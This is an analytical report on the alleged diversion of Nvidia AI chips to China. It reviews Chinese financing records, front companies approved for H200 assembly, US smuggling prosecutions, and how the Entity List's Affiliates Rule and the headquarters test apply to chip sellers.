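The H100, the Nvidia chip that US rules have kept out of China since 2022, has the same 16-bit rating as the H200, 989 teraflops (0.989 petaflops). A batch of 1,024 would supply 1,013 petaflops. Whoever wrote 989 petaflops most likely copied the rating of a single chip and used the wrong unit. Even if 989 petaflops is the real total, each chip would supply 0.966 petaflops, still close to an H100. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is rated at about 0.148 petaflops, so 1,024 of them would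 supply only 152.

That narrows the possibilities but does not identify the chip, because the H800, another version for China, had the same 16-bit rating as the H100. Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. A company could have bought H800 servers legally in the summer of 2023 and used them to raise money in 2024. An investigator would need a model number or an invoice to tell the two chips apart.

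The number of network cards suggests there may be more servers than the leases cover. In a common design, an AI server has eight chips, each with its own ConnectX-7 card, so 10,000 cards would be enough for about 1,250 servers. But the cards are also used in storage systems and in servers with permitted chips, and some may have been spares or stock for resale.

#### Tencent's reply

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, owns about 10% of Century Huatong. In 2020, Tencent announced a partnership with Shanghai's Songjiang district to develop the centre. A spokesperson told Reuters that Tencent had never owned or operated the project, and that others had used its name and trademarks without permission. The stake in Century Huatong was an investment in games. Tencent also denied ever having a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or its subsidiaries.

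The spokesperson added that Tencent uses data-centre hosting providers, so it is unclear whether it ever rented space or computing power at the site. Reuters found no evidence that Tencent had bought, rented or operated these servers. Nvidia, Century Litong and Century Huatong did not respond to requests for comment. Neither did AVIC, the state-backed aviation and defence group whose subsidiary financed one batch.

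### A rack that its maker recognised

Two days after the Reuters report, Bloomberg published a finding from Chinese financing records that did identify the chip model. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that the company Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang. Those chips are well above the H200 limit for case-by-case approval. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

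A second record lists a GB200 server at the same facility and names the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). On 30 November, Gigabyte said the GB300 rack was a sample it had shipped to Malaysia under a licence in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Registry entries almost never contain such details. How the rack got from Malaysia to China remains unconfirmed.

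This is much better evidence of diversion than the 764 servers and modules. A borrower could invent a rack to get a loan, but the manufacturer has accounted for the first leg of this rack's journey. A licence to ship to Malaysia would not by itself cover moving the rack on to China. Neither record includes the name of whoever moved it, and no court or agency has announced a finding about the rack.

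The size of the $14 million loan is puzzling. If the rack cost roughly as much as the Blackwell modules in Megaspeed's orders, its price was less than a quarter of the loan. The lender may have held other security, or the price inside China may have been several times higher. The loan agreement might explain the difference.

### Who owned the borrowers when they borrowed

The phrase "linked to Alice Huang" covers ties of very different kinds and dates. The main ties are through Kang Wei, the investor whom Caixin's sources described as Megaspeed's real decision-maker, and an associate, Huang Yu. Reuters could not reach any of the three, and did not accuse them in its report of breaking export rules over this equipment.

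| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | A government announcement names Kang as executive director of Shanghai Century Longteng |
| 2023 | Century Longteng forms Century Litong, and the manufacturer Jiangsu Lettall Electronic invests in it |
| By mid-2024 | Lettall owns all of Century Litong |
| May to December 2024 | Century Litong enters into the five leases |
| Early 2026 | Huang Yu's control of Wuhu Century Longteng, through investment vehicles, comes to an end |
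| April 2026 | Wuhu Century Longteng pledges the 252 modules |

An investment company linked to Kang and Huang Yu used to hold shares in Century Longteng, which Century Huatong now fully controls. But by mid-2024 Century Litong had left that group and belonged to Lettall, so for most of the lease period its ownership chain led to a different company. The Wuhu pledge also seems to have come after Huang Yu's control ended, though she may well have been in charge when the company acquired the modules. An undated chart of all these ties would make the family and its associates look like the owners of equipment that others were financing by then.

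Lettall's own disclosures are a useful check on the registry, because the parent and the lenders described the same business in separate documents for different readers. The disclosures record guarantees for Century Litong's equipment leases, and one from 2023 lists the Shanghai centre as a location for its server-rental business.

#### State money

Public money was involved in two cases. A Shanghai state-backed investment fund once held shares in Century Longteng, alongside the investment company linked to Kang and Huang Yu. AVIC's subsidiary financed 128 servers for Century Litong. In an ordinary finance lease, the subsidiary, which is part of a defence group, would legally own the servers.

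But a leasing company owns equipment mainly as security for the payments, and may never see the servers. State-backed funds and financiers also invest in many Chinese businesses, including local data centres. The records do not show that any state body chose the chips, knew where they came from or used them. Investigators who find AVIC's name on a lease have good reason to check who rented the computing power, but the lease alone is weak evidence that the armed forces did.

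#### How much each kind of link is worth

| Link | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Huang Yu's control of Wuhu Century Longteng until early 2026 | She could choose the people who ran it at the time |
| Lease or pledge | The lease from AVIC's subsidiary to Century Litong | Money changed hands over particular equipment |
| Shared executive | Kang at Century Longteng in 2022 | He could act for that company in that year |
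| One past directorship | Alice Huang's former seat on the board of a company in which Century Huatong owns 70% | She and Century Huatong had an interest in the same company, perhaps at different times |

This order applies to the question of control. A lease that names a building is more useful than any shareholding for locating servers. The directorship, reported in AsiaOne's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $349m in AI servers in China, records show* (2026), is the weakest of the four because a board seat can be nominal and may have ended before Century Huatong bought in. It is slightly stronger evidence because Century Huatong also holds an interest in 7Road Holdings, whose overseas subsidiary became Megaspeed. If the company in question had since closed, the investigator would need its old filings to learn whether the two had been there at the same time. An unnamed source's account of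 a closer relationship would be a separate claim that the directorship does not confirm.

Ownership records can miss common control. *Alice Huang's Rise* (Zhou 2026) describes a ruling by China's securities regulator against Hexi Investment, the firm Kang founded. Hexi traded one listed company's shares through several funds and brokerage accounts, which together held more than 5% from January to May 2015 and 8.3% at their peak. Hexi did not report the holding, though the law required it to. On a shareholder list, those accounts could have looked like unrelated investors. The ruling concerns share disclosure, not chips, but such rulings are public and can reveal a connection that a company register does not.

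### Empty offices at companies with US approval

In November 2026, the New York Times found some of the familiar signs of a front at Chinese companies that the US government had examined and approved. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of the investigation, begins at the registered address of New Matrix, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The reporters found a bare grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it.

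The Commerce Department had approved New Matrix earlier in the year to assemble Nvidia H200 chips into servers. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), Chinese corporate records show that two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the files of companies connected to Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin. Wise Road is a Chinese private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) stresses that this is the analysts' inference and that no government has confirmed it. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

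The second company, Maginfra, had an apparently unused office when the same newspaper looked into it in September. Analysts connect it to Inspur, a server manufacturer on the Entity List since 2023. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026) cites shared patents and staff as the basis for the connection. Patents are a good source because two companies rarely appear on the same one by accident and the filing is dated. Shared staff are weaker evidence, since they may simply have changed employers.

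An empty registered office is more suspicious in mainland China than in Hong Kong, where companies routinely use a service provider's address. Under Chinese company law, the registered address is supposed to be the company's main office. But local authorities often let new firms register at shared addresses, and a server assembler would work in a factory. Finding that factory, or establishing that there wasn't one, would tell investigators more than another visit to the office.

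New Matrix's formation date is less suspicious than it looks. The company was 17 months old when the story appeared, so it was formed around June 2025. President Trump did not allow H200 sales to China until late that year. Whoever set the company up could not have known that this licence would be available, though they may have had other chips in mind.

The published evidence does not show that Wise Road owns New Matrix. The ties are overlaps between people, closer to the shared executive in the table than to a majority stake. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* calls the related firms "sanctioned", but the Entity List restricts exports to a company and does not freeze its assets. BIS had also suspended its rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms, so even a majority stake would not have automatically applied the listing's restrictions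 to New Matrix, though it would have been a factor for officials to weigh.

Retellings have already confused some of the facts. HardverFokusz.hu says Li Bin founded New Matrix, but Times of AI says he founded Wise Road, which would make the link indirect. Tom's Hardware describes both companies as cleared to purchase chips, but New Matrix's permission was for assembly. Since an assembler works for customers, an investigator would next want to know who New Matrix's customers are.

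About two dozen Chinese firms have approval to buy or handle H200s, people familiar with the decisions told the New York Times. They include well-known companies such as Baidu and BYD. Two others, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. That makes four firms of concern out of roughly 24, but this isn't a failure rate, since the newspaper may not have examined every firm equally closely.

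BIS said it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. Nvidia's spokesman said it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure buyers followed the licence terms. Officials may have known about the ties and accepted them with conditions, or they may have missed what reporters found by visiting an office and reading Chinese corporate records. The licence files would show which of these happened, but they are not public.

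Approval also doesn't show that chips were delivered, so New Matrix may not have assembled any servers. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. Times of AI, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November, while Beijing limited imports in favour of domestic chips.

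## What criminal cases reveal about the companies used

Reporters cannot read the Commerce Department's licence file on New Matrix, but criminal investigators can demand such files, along with bank statements and private messages. A prosecution therefore lets outsiders compare a company's public record with what investigators found.

The US chip-smuggling cases announced between November 2025 and October 2026 suggest that a search for hidden owners would often have failed to uncover the smuggling. Prosecutors or reporters have named three American companies that bought the chips: Janford Realtor, Hao Global and EarthMade Computer. According to prosecutors, each belonged to people who lived in the United States and ran the purchases themselves. They did not need a nominee like Mr Crane, because they were hiding their customer rather than their ownership. A complete and accurate ownership register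 would have identified the right people but shown no connection to China.

### Four or five cases, and $974 million

Dennis (2026), in *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*, counts four cases, 11 people and roughly $974 million. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five cases and 14 defendants. The difference is almost certainly an Atlanta case with three defendants, which Dennis leaves out.

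| Case | People charged | Amount in the total | What the amount measures | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | 4 | $3.89 million | Wire transfers from China | Indictment, November 2025 |
| Houston (Hao Global) | 3, plus the company | $160 million | Chips exported, and attempts | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two men pleaded not guilty |
| Manhattan (Supermicro servers) | 3 | $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one man at large |
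| Los Angeles (EarthMade) | 1 | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | Indictment, September 2026 |
| Atlanta (Thai buyers) | 3 | None | A $170 million order that fell through | Complaints, March 2026 |

The four amounts add up to $974 million, but as Dennis acknowledges, they measure different things. The Manhattan amount covers only late April to mid-May 2025. The buyer in that case bought about $2.5 billion of servers over 2024 and 2025, and using that figure would raise the total to almost $3 billion. The Houston amount includes chips that agents stopped, but the total counts nothing for the Atlanta order, which also failed. The total is a poor estimate of what reached China, and it is safer to quote each case separately.

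The cases are also at different legal stages. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement that there are good grounds to charge someone, and an indictment is a formal charge from a grand jury, but neither tests the evidence. A guilty plea is an admission in court that leads to a conviction without a trial, and it binds only the defendant who makes it. EconoTimes mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not identify the cases.

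### A property company that bought chips

Janford Realtor, LLC was a Tampa company owned and controlled by Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that it never took part in a property deal. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the indictment, Ho, Li and a third man, Jing Chen, found customers in China for Nvidia chips, then ordered them through Janford and a second, unnamed American company.

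The indictment describes four exports. In the first two, between October 2024 and January 2025, 400 Nvidia A100 chips allegedly reached China through Malaysia or Thailand. Agents disrupted the other two, which involved ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s.

American companies register with a state, and many states do not publish the owners of a limited liability company. A search of Florida's register would still have turned up the most useful clue, which was that Janford's name suggested a real-estate business. Fox 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, questioned why a realty company would be sending graphics processors to Malaysia and Thailand. The mismatch could have been innocent, as it might be for Alder, the invented server buyer that used to sell kitchen supplies, if a genuine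 investor had bought it and changed its business. But a seller who noticed Janford's name could have asked the company to explain it and checked whether it held a Florida real-estate licence.

Janford's supplier may not have wanted to investigate it. Prosecutors allege that Brian Raymond, who supplied Janford through his electronics company in Alabama, was part of the conspiracy. If so, the person best placed to question the order was involved in the scheme. Whoever sold the chips to Raymond's company would have seen an ordinary purchase by an electronics firm. To catch Janford, that earlier seller would have had to ask who Raymond's company was selling to.

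The US Department of Justice does not give Janford's formation date in its announcement, but in an earlier California case the date was a clue. Prosecutors said in August 2025 that the two people behind ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, founded it shortly after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). BIS's check for buyers founded after October 2022 would have flagged ALX Solutions, but it would also have flagged many legitimate new companies.

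### Hao Global's false end users

The Houston case has the fullest public record. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, and the court unsealed the case that December. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

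Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets of its own. A Texas register entry would not have shown this, because it contains no balance sheet, but it does give an address. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) reports that Hao Global had given vacant office suites as its places of business. A visit would have been worthwhile, even though vacant suites prove little by themselves.

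The Wire China, a news magazine that covers Chinese business, used the court file to reconstruct Hao Global's purchases from the computer maker Lenovo. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The boards went from North Carolina to New York, then by air to Singapore and Hong Kong.

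For the second order, 300 baseboards for $55.6 million, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. The real buyer this time was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. Looking up the Thai company would not have exposed the lie if the company existed, because Hsu lied about where the boards would go, not about who owned the company. Lenovo could have found out only by contacting the Thai company independently and getting proof that it had ordered 300 baseboards and had somewhere to run them.

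Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The company called the transaction a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

### What the registers showed about Fortune Global

Fortune Global is the best test of company records in any of these cases because its public file can be compared with the court evidence. It was not among the defendants announced in December 2025. Its Hong Kong file shows that it was formed in 2020 and has a single shareholder, an individual with a very common Chinese name. Judging by that file alone, it appears to be an established local business with no Chinese parent, and it is old enough to pass the check for new firms.

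Reporters at The Wire China concluded that a Shenzhen company, Shengda Global Service Technology, controlled Fortune Global. They had two public clues from outside the Hong Kong register. Somebody had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had described the company in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. The supplier's statement is the better clue because a supplier has some reason to know who owns its customer, though it can be wrong about the legal relationship. Shengda did not reply to the magazine's questions, and both companies' English-language websites disappeared soon after the magazine asked.

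The government relied partly on the same kind of source. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement, cites "certain public financial records" that placed the Hong Kong company in the Shenzhen company's corporate network. Someone without any legal powers could therefore have made this connection in 2024.

Without bank records, an investigator would have had little reason to look up Fortune Global among the well over a million companies on the Hong Kong register, because its name was not on Hsu's order. The bank records show that Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025, and that Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit two days later. From those two entries, an investigator could connect the Texas buyer to a Hong Kong payer, then use public documents to trace the payer to Shenzhen. Other money was harder to follow. CyberScoop's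 *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, citing court documents, reports that Hsu received payments from Chinese sources through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

### Evidence from a New Jersey warehouse

The government had other advantages besides bank records. In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta detained a shipment of Hsu's whose paperwork misdescribed the goods. In May they received information about pallets of Nvidia equipment in a New Jersey warehouse. According to the sworn complaint against Fanyue Gong, which the US Department of Justice published, an undercover agent then watched two workers cover the Nvidia labels with others reading "SANDKYAN". Agents searched public sources for a brand or company of that name and found none. That result would have meant little on its own, but an agent had already seen the workers put the name over Nvidia's.

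Much of this evidence came from people who agreed to talk. The warehouse operator's representative gave agents photographs and delivery orders, which listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. One of the workers described how Gong had hired him, and a group chat about the labelling included dates, addresses and quantities. A good reporter might have persuaded the same people to speak, but only the agents could detain the goods.

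The conspirators apparently thought someone had stolen them. A person connected with the Hong Kong company offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return if inspectors could examine them first. Fox alleges that Benlin Yuan helped arrange the inspection and later discussed what false story to tell BIS. Gong and Yuan had pleaded not guilty when The Wire China reported on the case in early 2026.

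Neither man's company looked like a front. The Wire China identifies Gong's as a New York firm that provided computer services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. Yuan ran Asiacom Americas, a data-centre contractor in Virginia. Its Chinese parent, Beijing Asiacom, is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, so the ownership was public. Beijing Asiacom's accounts named Shengda as a major supplier as recently as 2022, so a published document connected two of the businesses well before the arrests. At the time, a reader could reasonably have inferred only an ordinary trading relationship from it.

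### Established sellers and real warehouses

EarthMade Computer, a computer reseller in California's City of Industry, would have been much harder to pick out than Janford, because its records would lead anyone to expect it to order servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) found that the company's website offered a wide range of servers and several Nvidia products. Prosecutors charged its owner, Greg Lui, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He has not been convicted on those charges.

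The warning sign was in the payments EarthMade received, which would not appear in a company register. According to the indictment, two Malaysian shipping companies paid it more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods and do not pay for them, so EarthMade's bank had reason to question the payments. In one transaction, Lui allegedly had 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, shipped to Kuala Lumpur. The export papers named permitted end users and destinations, but according to prosecutors, an accomplice later admitted to an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received the servers.

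In the Manhattan case, the alleged front could pass a site visit. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, posed as the end user of servers that were then sent to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw not guilty, according to EconoTimes, while Chang remains at large.

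Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping its purchases. Some stood in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance staff recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers could therefore be fooled, which complicates the usual advice to settle doubts by visiting the site. It would be much harder to fool an inspector who switched on a random sample of servers and read the serial numbers stored in the chips.

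### An order that failed the seller's checks

The Atlanta case is the closest there is to a test of ordinary customer checks. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai company. He certified that the servers were not destined for China and paid over $20 million in advance.

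The plan began to fail when English asked the California seller to copy two associates, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, on an email. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not. The sale fell through, as did an attempt the following April to buy 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company. Nvidia told CRN that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

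Investigators later obtained the men's messages. When Kelly wrote that the seller wanted details of the company's customers and revenue, English answered, "I fake these weeks ago." A register search could have helped the seller check the claimed revenue, since Thai companies generally file annual accounts that outsiders can consult. Prosecutors have not published the names of the Thai companies, so nobody outside the case can run this check. All three men are presumed innocent.

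A case in Singapore also concerns what buyers told their suppliers. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied about who would use the servers they were buying. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the next month that the servers came from Dell and Supermicro and went on to Malaysia, and that their final destination was uncertain. The transactions totalled about US$390 million. By mid-2025 the court had adjourned the case several times and no trial had begun. Because the charge is fraud on the supplier, prosecutors must prove the lie but don't have to prove that any chip reached China. Accurate company entries at ACRA would not answer the allegation.

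### What a search could have found on the day of the first order

| Company | Alleged or admitted real buyer | What a search could have shown | What took legal powers or inside witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Customers in China | A property company's name on a chip order | $3.89 million in wires; false contracts |
| Hao Global, Houston area (admitted) | A Shenzhen company, then Fortune Global | One owner; an address that a visitor would have found vacant | Payments from China; false end users |
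| Fortune Global, Hong Kong | Shengda, as reporters infer | Formation in 2020 and one shareholder; website and supplier filings pointing to Shengda | Its role in the order, from a $1.5 million payment |
| EarthMade, City of Industry | A buyer in China | An ordinary computer reseller | $176 million from shipping companies |
| Company-1, Southeast Asia | Customers in China | Unknown, as prosecutors have not named it | Messages; camera footage of dummy servers |
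| Two Thai companies | Customers in China | Unknown, for the same reason | Messages about invented company details |
| Singapore buyers | Not established in public | Local companies with entries at ACRA | What the men told suppliers |

Company records could have given a sceptical seller reason to question Janford and Hao Global, and ALX in the earlier case, because these firms were thin, new or in the wrong trade. The records would have been little help with EarthMade, which had a plausible business, or with an order whose only false entry was the name of the end user. These harder cases involved most of the money, with EarthMade and Company-1 accounting for $810 million of the $974 million.

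### Why court cases cannot give a success rate

A register search works in about half of the cases in the table, but it may work less often against smugglers in general, because investigators may be much better at catching careless ones. One man, for example, made little effort to look like a chip buyer and bought chips through a company called Realtor.

Suppose there are 100 fronts, 40 careless and 60 careful. A register search would flag 32 of the careless ones (80%) and 6 of the careful ones (10%), for an overall success rate of 38%. Suppose also that the authorities catch 20 of the careless fronts and 5 of the careful ones, whether or not a search would have flagged them. Of those 25, a search would have flagged 16 careless fronts and, on average, half a careful one. Anyone estimating the success rate from the court cases alone would get 66%.

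The bias can also run in the opposite direction, making register checks look less effective than they are. When a seller looks up a new customer, dislikes what it finds and declines the order, there is usually no smuggling to prosecute and nobody hears about it. The Atlanta case is unusual because prosecutors brought charges over sales that never happened. If register checks stop many clumsy fronts, the ones that reach court will be those the checks missed. The size of either bias is unknown.

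The criminal cases also include no honest companies, so they can't show how often register checks would raise false alarms, which matter a great deal when fronts are rare among new buyers. To measure both false alarms and missed fronts, a chip seller would have to draw a random sample of past customers, search the registers as they stood on the day of each order, and establish where every server went. Sellers have the order records for such a study, but so far the public has information only on the fronts that were caught.

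## How export rules and chip sellers use ownership findings

A chip seller that discovers a blacklisted company owns part of a new customer may have to stop the sale, apply for a licence or ask more questions. Which of these it must do depends on the size of the stake, where the parent company has its headquarters and the date. The date matters at the moment because BIS suspended the widest US ownership rule in 2025, about six weeks after it took effect.

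### A listing covers only the company it names

Officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a rule BIS later suspended, describes the older standard, which applies again during the suspension. Under that standard, a listing covers the named company and its branches in the same country. It doesn't cover a subsidiary that is a separate legal person, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS lists that too. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia is also outside the listing, unless the seller has information that the goods are meant for the Chinese company.

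A listed company that only changes its name is still the same legal person, so the restrictions should still apply to it. A search for the old name may miss it, but a search by registration number would find it. The listing does not cover a newly formed company. Forming one in Hong Kong costs about US$200, while adding it to the list requires a committee vote and a published rule.

Subsidiaries of a listed company can remain unlisted for years, as happened with the Chinese server manufacturer Inspur. The United States listed Inspur Group in 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). The Commerce Department said the subsidiaries had contributed to supercomputers for the Chinese military. The notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) names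 companies such as Inspur Electronic Information Industry, which a search for "Inspur" would have found easily. The obstacle during those two years was the scope of the listing rather than hidden ownership.

Other subsidiaries are harder to spot. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, examined procurement records for Haucore, an Inspur subsidiary whose name would not have alerted a seller to the connection. Before the United States designated it, Haucore was buying advanced components from Western companies and selling to Chinese defence customers. In 2021 it supplied a laser diode to a nuclear-weapons research institute whose parent academy had been on the Entity List since 2020.

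Inspur's American subsidiary, Inspur Systems, later took the name Aivres. This Californian company received the $804 million server order from Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS did not include Aivres among the six Inspur subsidiaries it listed in March 2025, or name it in the November 2026 action against Megaspeed's group. A seller should still search the current list, because BIS adds names throughout the year.

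Aivres's legal position is also unusual because it is a US company. A sale between two US companies inside the United States is not normally an export, and the Affiliates Rule excludes US companies regardless of who owns them. Restoring the rule would therefore not restrict Aivres as a buyer, though Aivres would still need any licence that applied to the servers it shipped abroad.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts shares

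The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners. Exactly 50% is enough, so the rule can cover a company whose listed owners cannot outvote its other shareholders.

Consider Ivy Components, the invented company on the Entity List, and Maple, another invented listed company.

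| Company | Who owns it | Listed share | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettle | Ivy 30%, Maple 25%, a local founder 45% | 55% | Restricted |
| Oak | Nettle 50%, unlisted investors 50% | 50%, through Nettle | Restricted |
| Rowan | Ivy 30%, an unidentified shareholder 25%, a local founder 45% | 30% to 55% | The seller must find out, obtain a licence or have a valid exception |

Ivy and Maple each own less than half of Nettle, but together they own 55%. If BIS reviews Ivy's applications with a presumption of denial and Maple's case by case, Nettle gets Ivy's stricter terms, even if Ivy has the smaller stake. If Maple sold 6% of Nettle to an unlisted buyer, the listed owners' combined share would fall to 49% and the automatic restriction would end.

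The rule applies to one ownership link at a time. Nettle is restricted, so its whole 50% stake in Oak counts. Multiplying the percentages gives 27.5% (55% of 50%), which is the listed owners' economic share of Oak, and an aggregator that used this figure would wrongly clear Oak.

Rowan's seller knows that one shareholder is listed but can't establish the total listed share. BIS added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for this situation. A seller who knows of a listed owner must determine the percentage. If it can't, it must obtain whatever licence the listed owner would need, unless an exception applies. Sometimes the seller can settle the question with arithmetic. If the unidentified stake in Rowan were 15%, the listed share could not exceed 45%, provided the founder really owned the other 55%.

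BIS treats a listed party's stake below 50%, or a shared director, as a warning sign that calls for more investigation, but neither triggers the restriction. The committee can also list a company by name at any level of ownership. BIS asked the public whether the 50% threshold should be lower.

### A rule on hold

BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025) traces the decision to an announcement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a White House fact sheet of 1 November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

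The suspension is poor evidence that the rule was unworkable. BIS said it had not considered public comments on the rule when it extended the suspension, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of a trade truce with China.

BIS justifies the rule by arguing that listed companies can form new companies faster than officials can add them to the list. It also argues that exporters already apply a similar 50% test under Treasury sanctions, so they should have the necessary procedures. That is true of large exporters but probably less true of small computer resellers.

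The main objection is the burden on sellers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* describes "eye-popping obligations" to investigate customers' ownership. BIS concedes that the work takes more time, especially when a listed company is privately held, and that the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company. BIS points sellers to commercial databases, but these can be out of date or trace ownership only as far as a company whose owner isn't public. Liability is also strict, so a seller can face a penalty for supplying a restricted company even if it didn't know about the listed owners, though its knowledge affects the size of the penalty.

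BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 more licence applications a year. That figure is a poor measure of the total burden because it excludes the customers a seller would have to investigate before finding that no application was necessary.

On balance, the rule would close a gap for subsidiaries with accurate ownership records, such as Inspur's. It would be much less effective against companies set up to deceive, and honest sellers would bear most of the cost of trying to catch such companies.

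### The headquarters test after November 2026

The headquarters test depends on whether a buyer or its ultimate parent is based in China or another restricted country, not on the Entity List or an ownership percentage. After BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test applies to overseas subsidiaries, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether a loophole had ever existed.

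The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the headquarters test from companies that buy chips to companies that use them remotely. As Morrison Foerster explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that meet the test. The threshold for "significant" is a combined performance score of 12 million. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres that operate as one, so splitting a customer's work between two of them does not avoid the threshold.

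An H200 scores about 15,824 (989 × 16), so the limit is roughly:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each

Alder's 200 servers, with 1,600 H200s, would score about 25.3 million. If Alder put them in Japan and rented them all to Dune, the invented Chinese cloud company, the arrangement would need a licence even if a Japanese family genuinely owned Alder. If Alder rented Dune only 90 servers, the arrangement would stay below the limit, but a later increase could require a licence because the rule also covers changes in how a data centre uses its chips.

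Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable", so the new rule doesn't settle whether those deals broke earlier rules.

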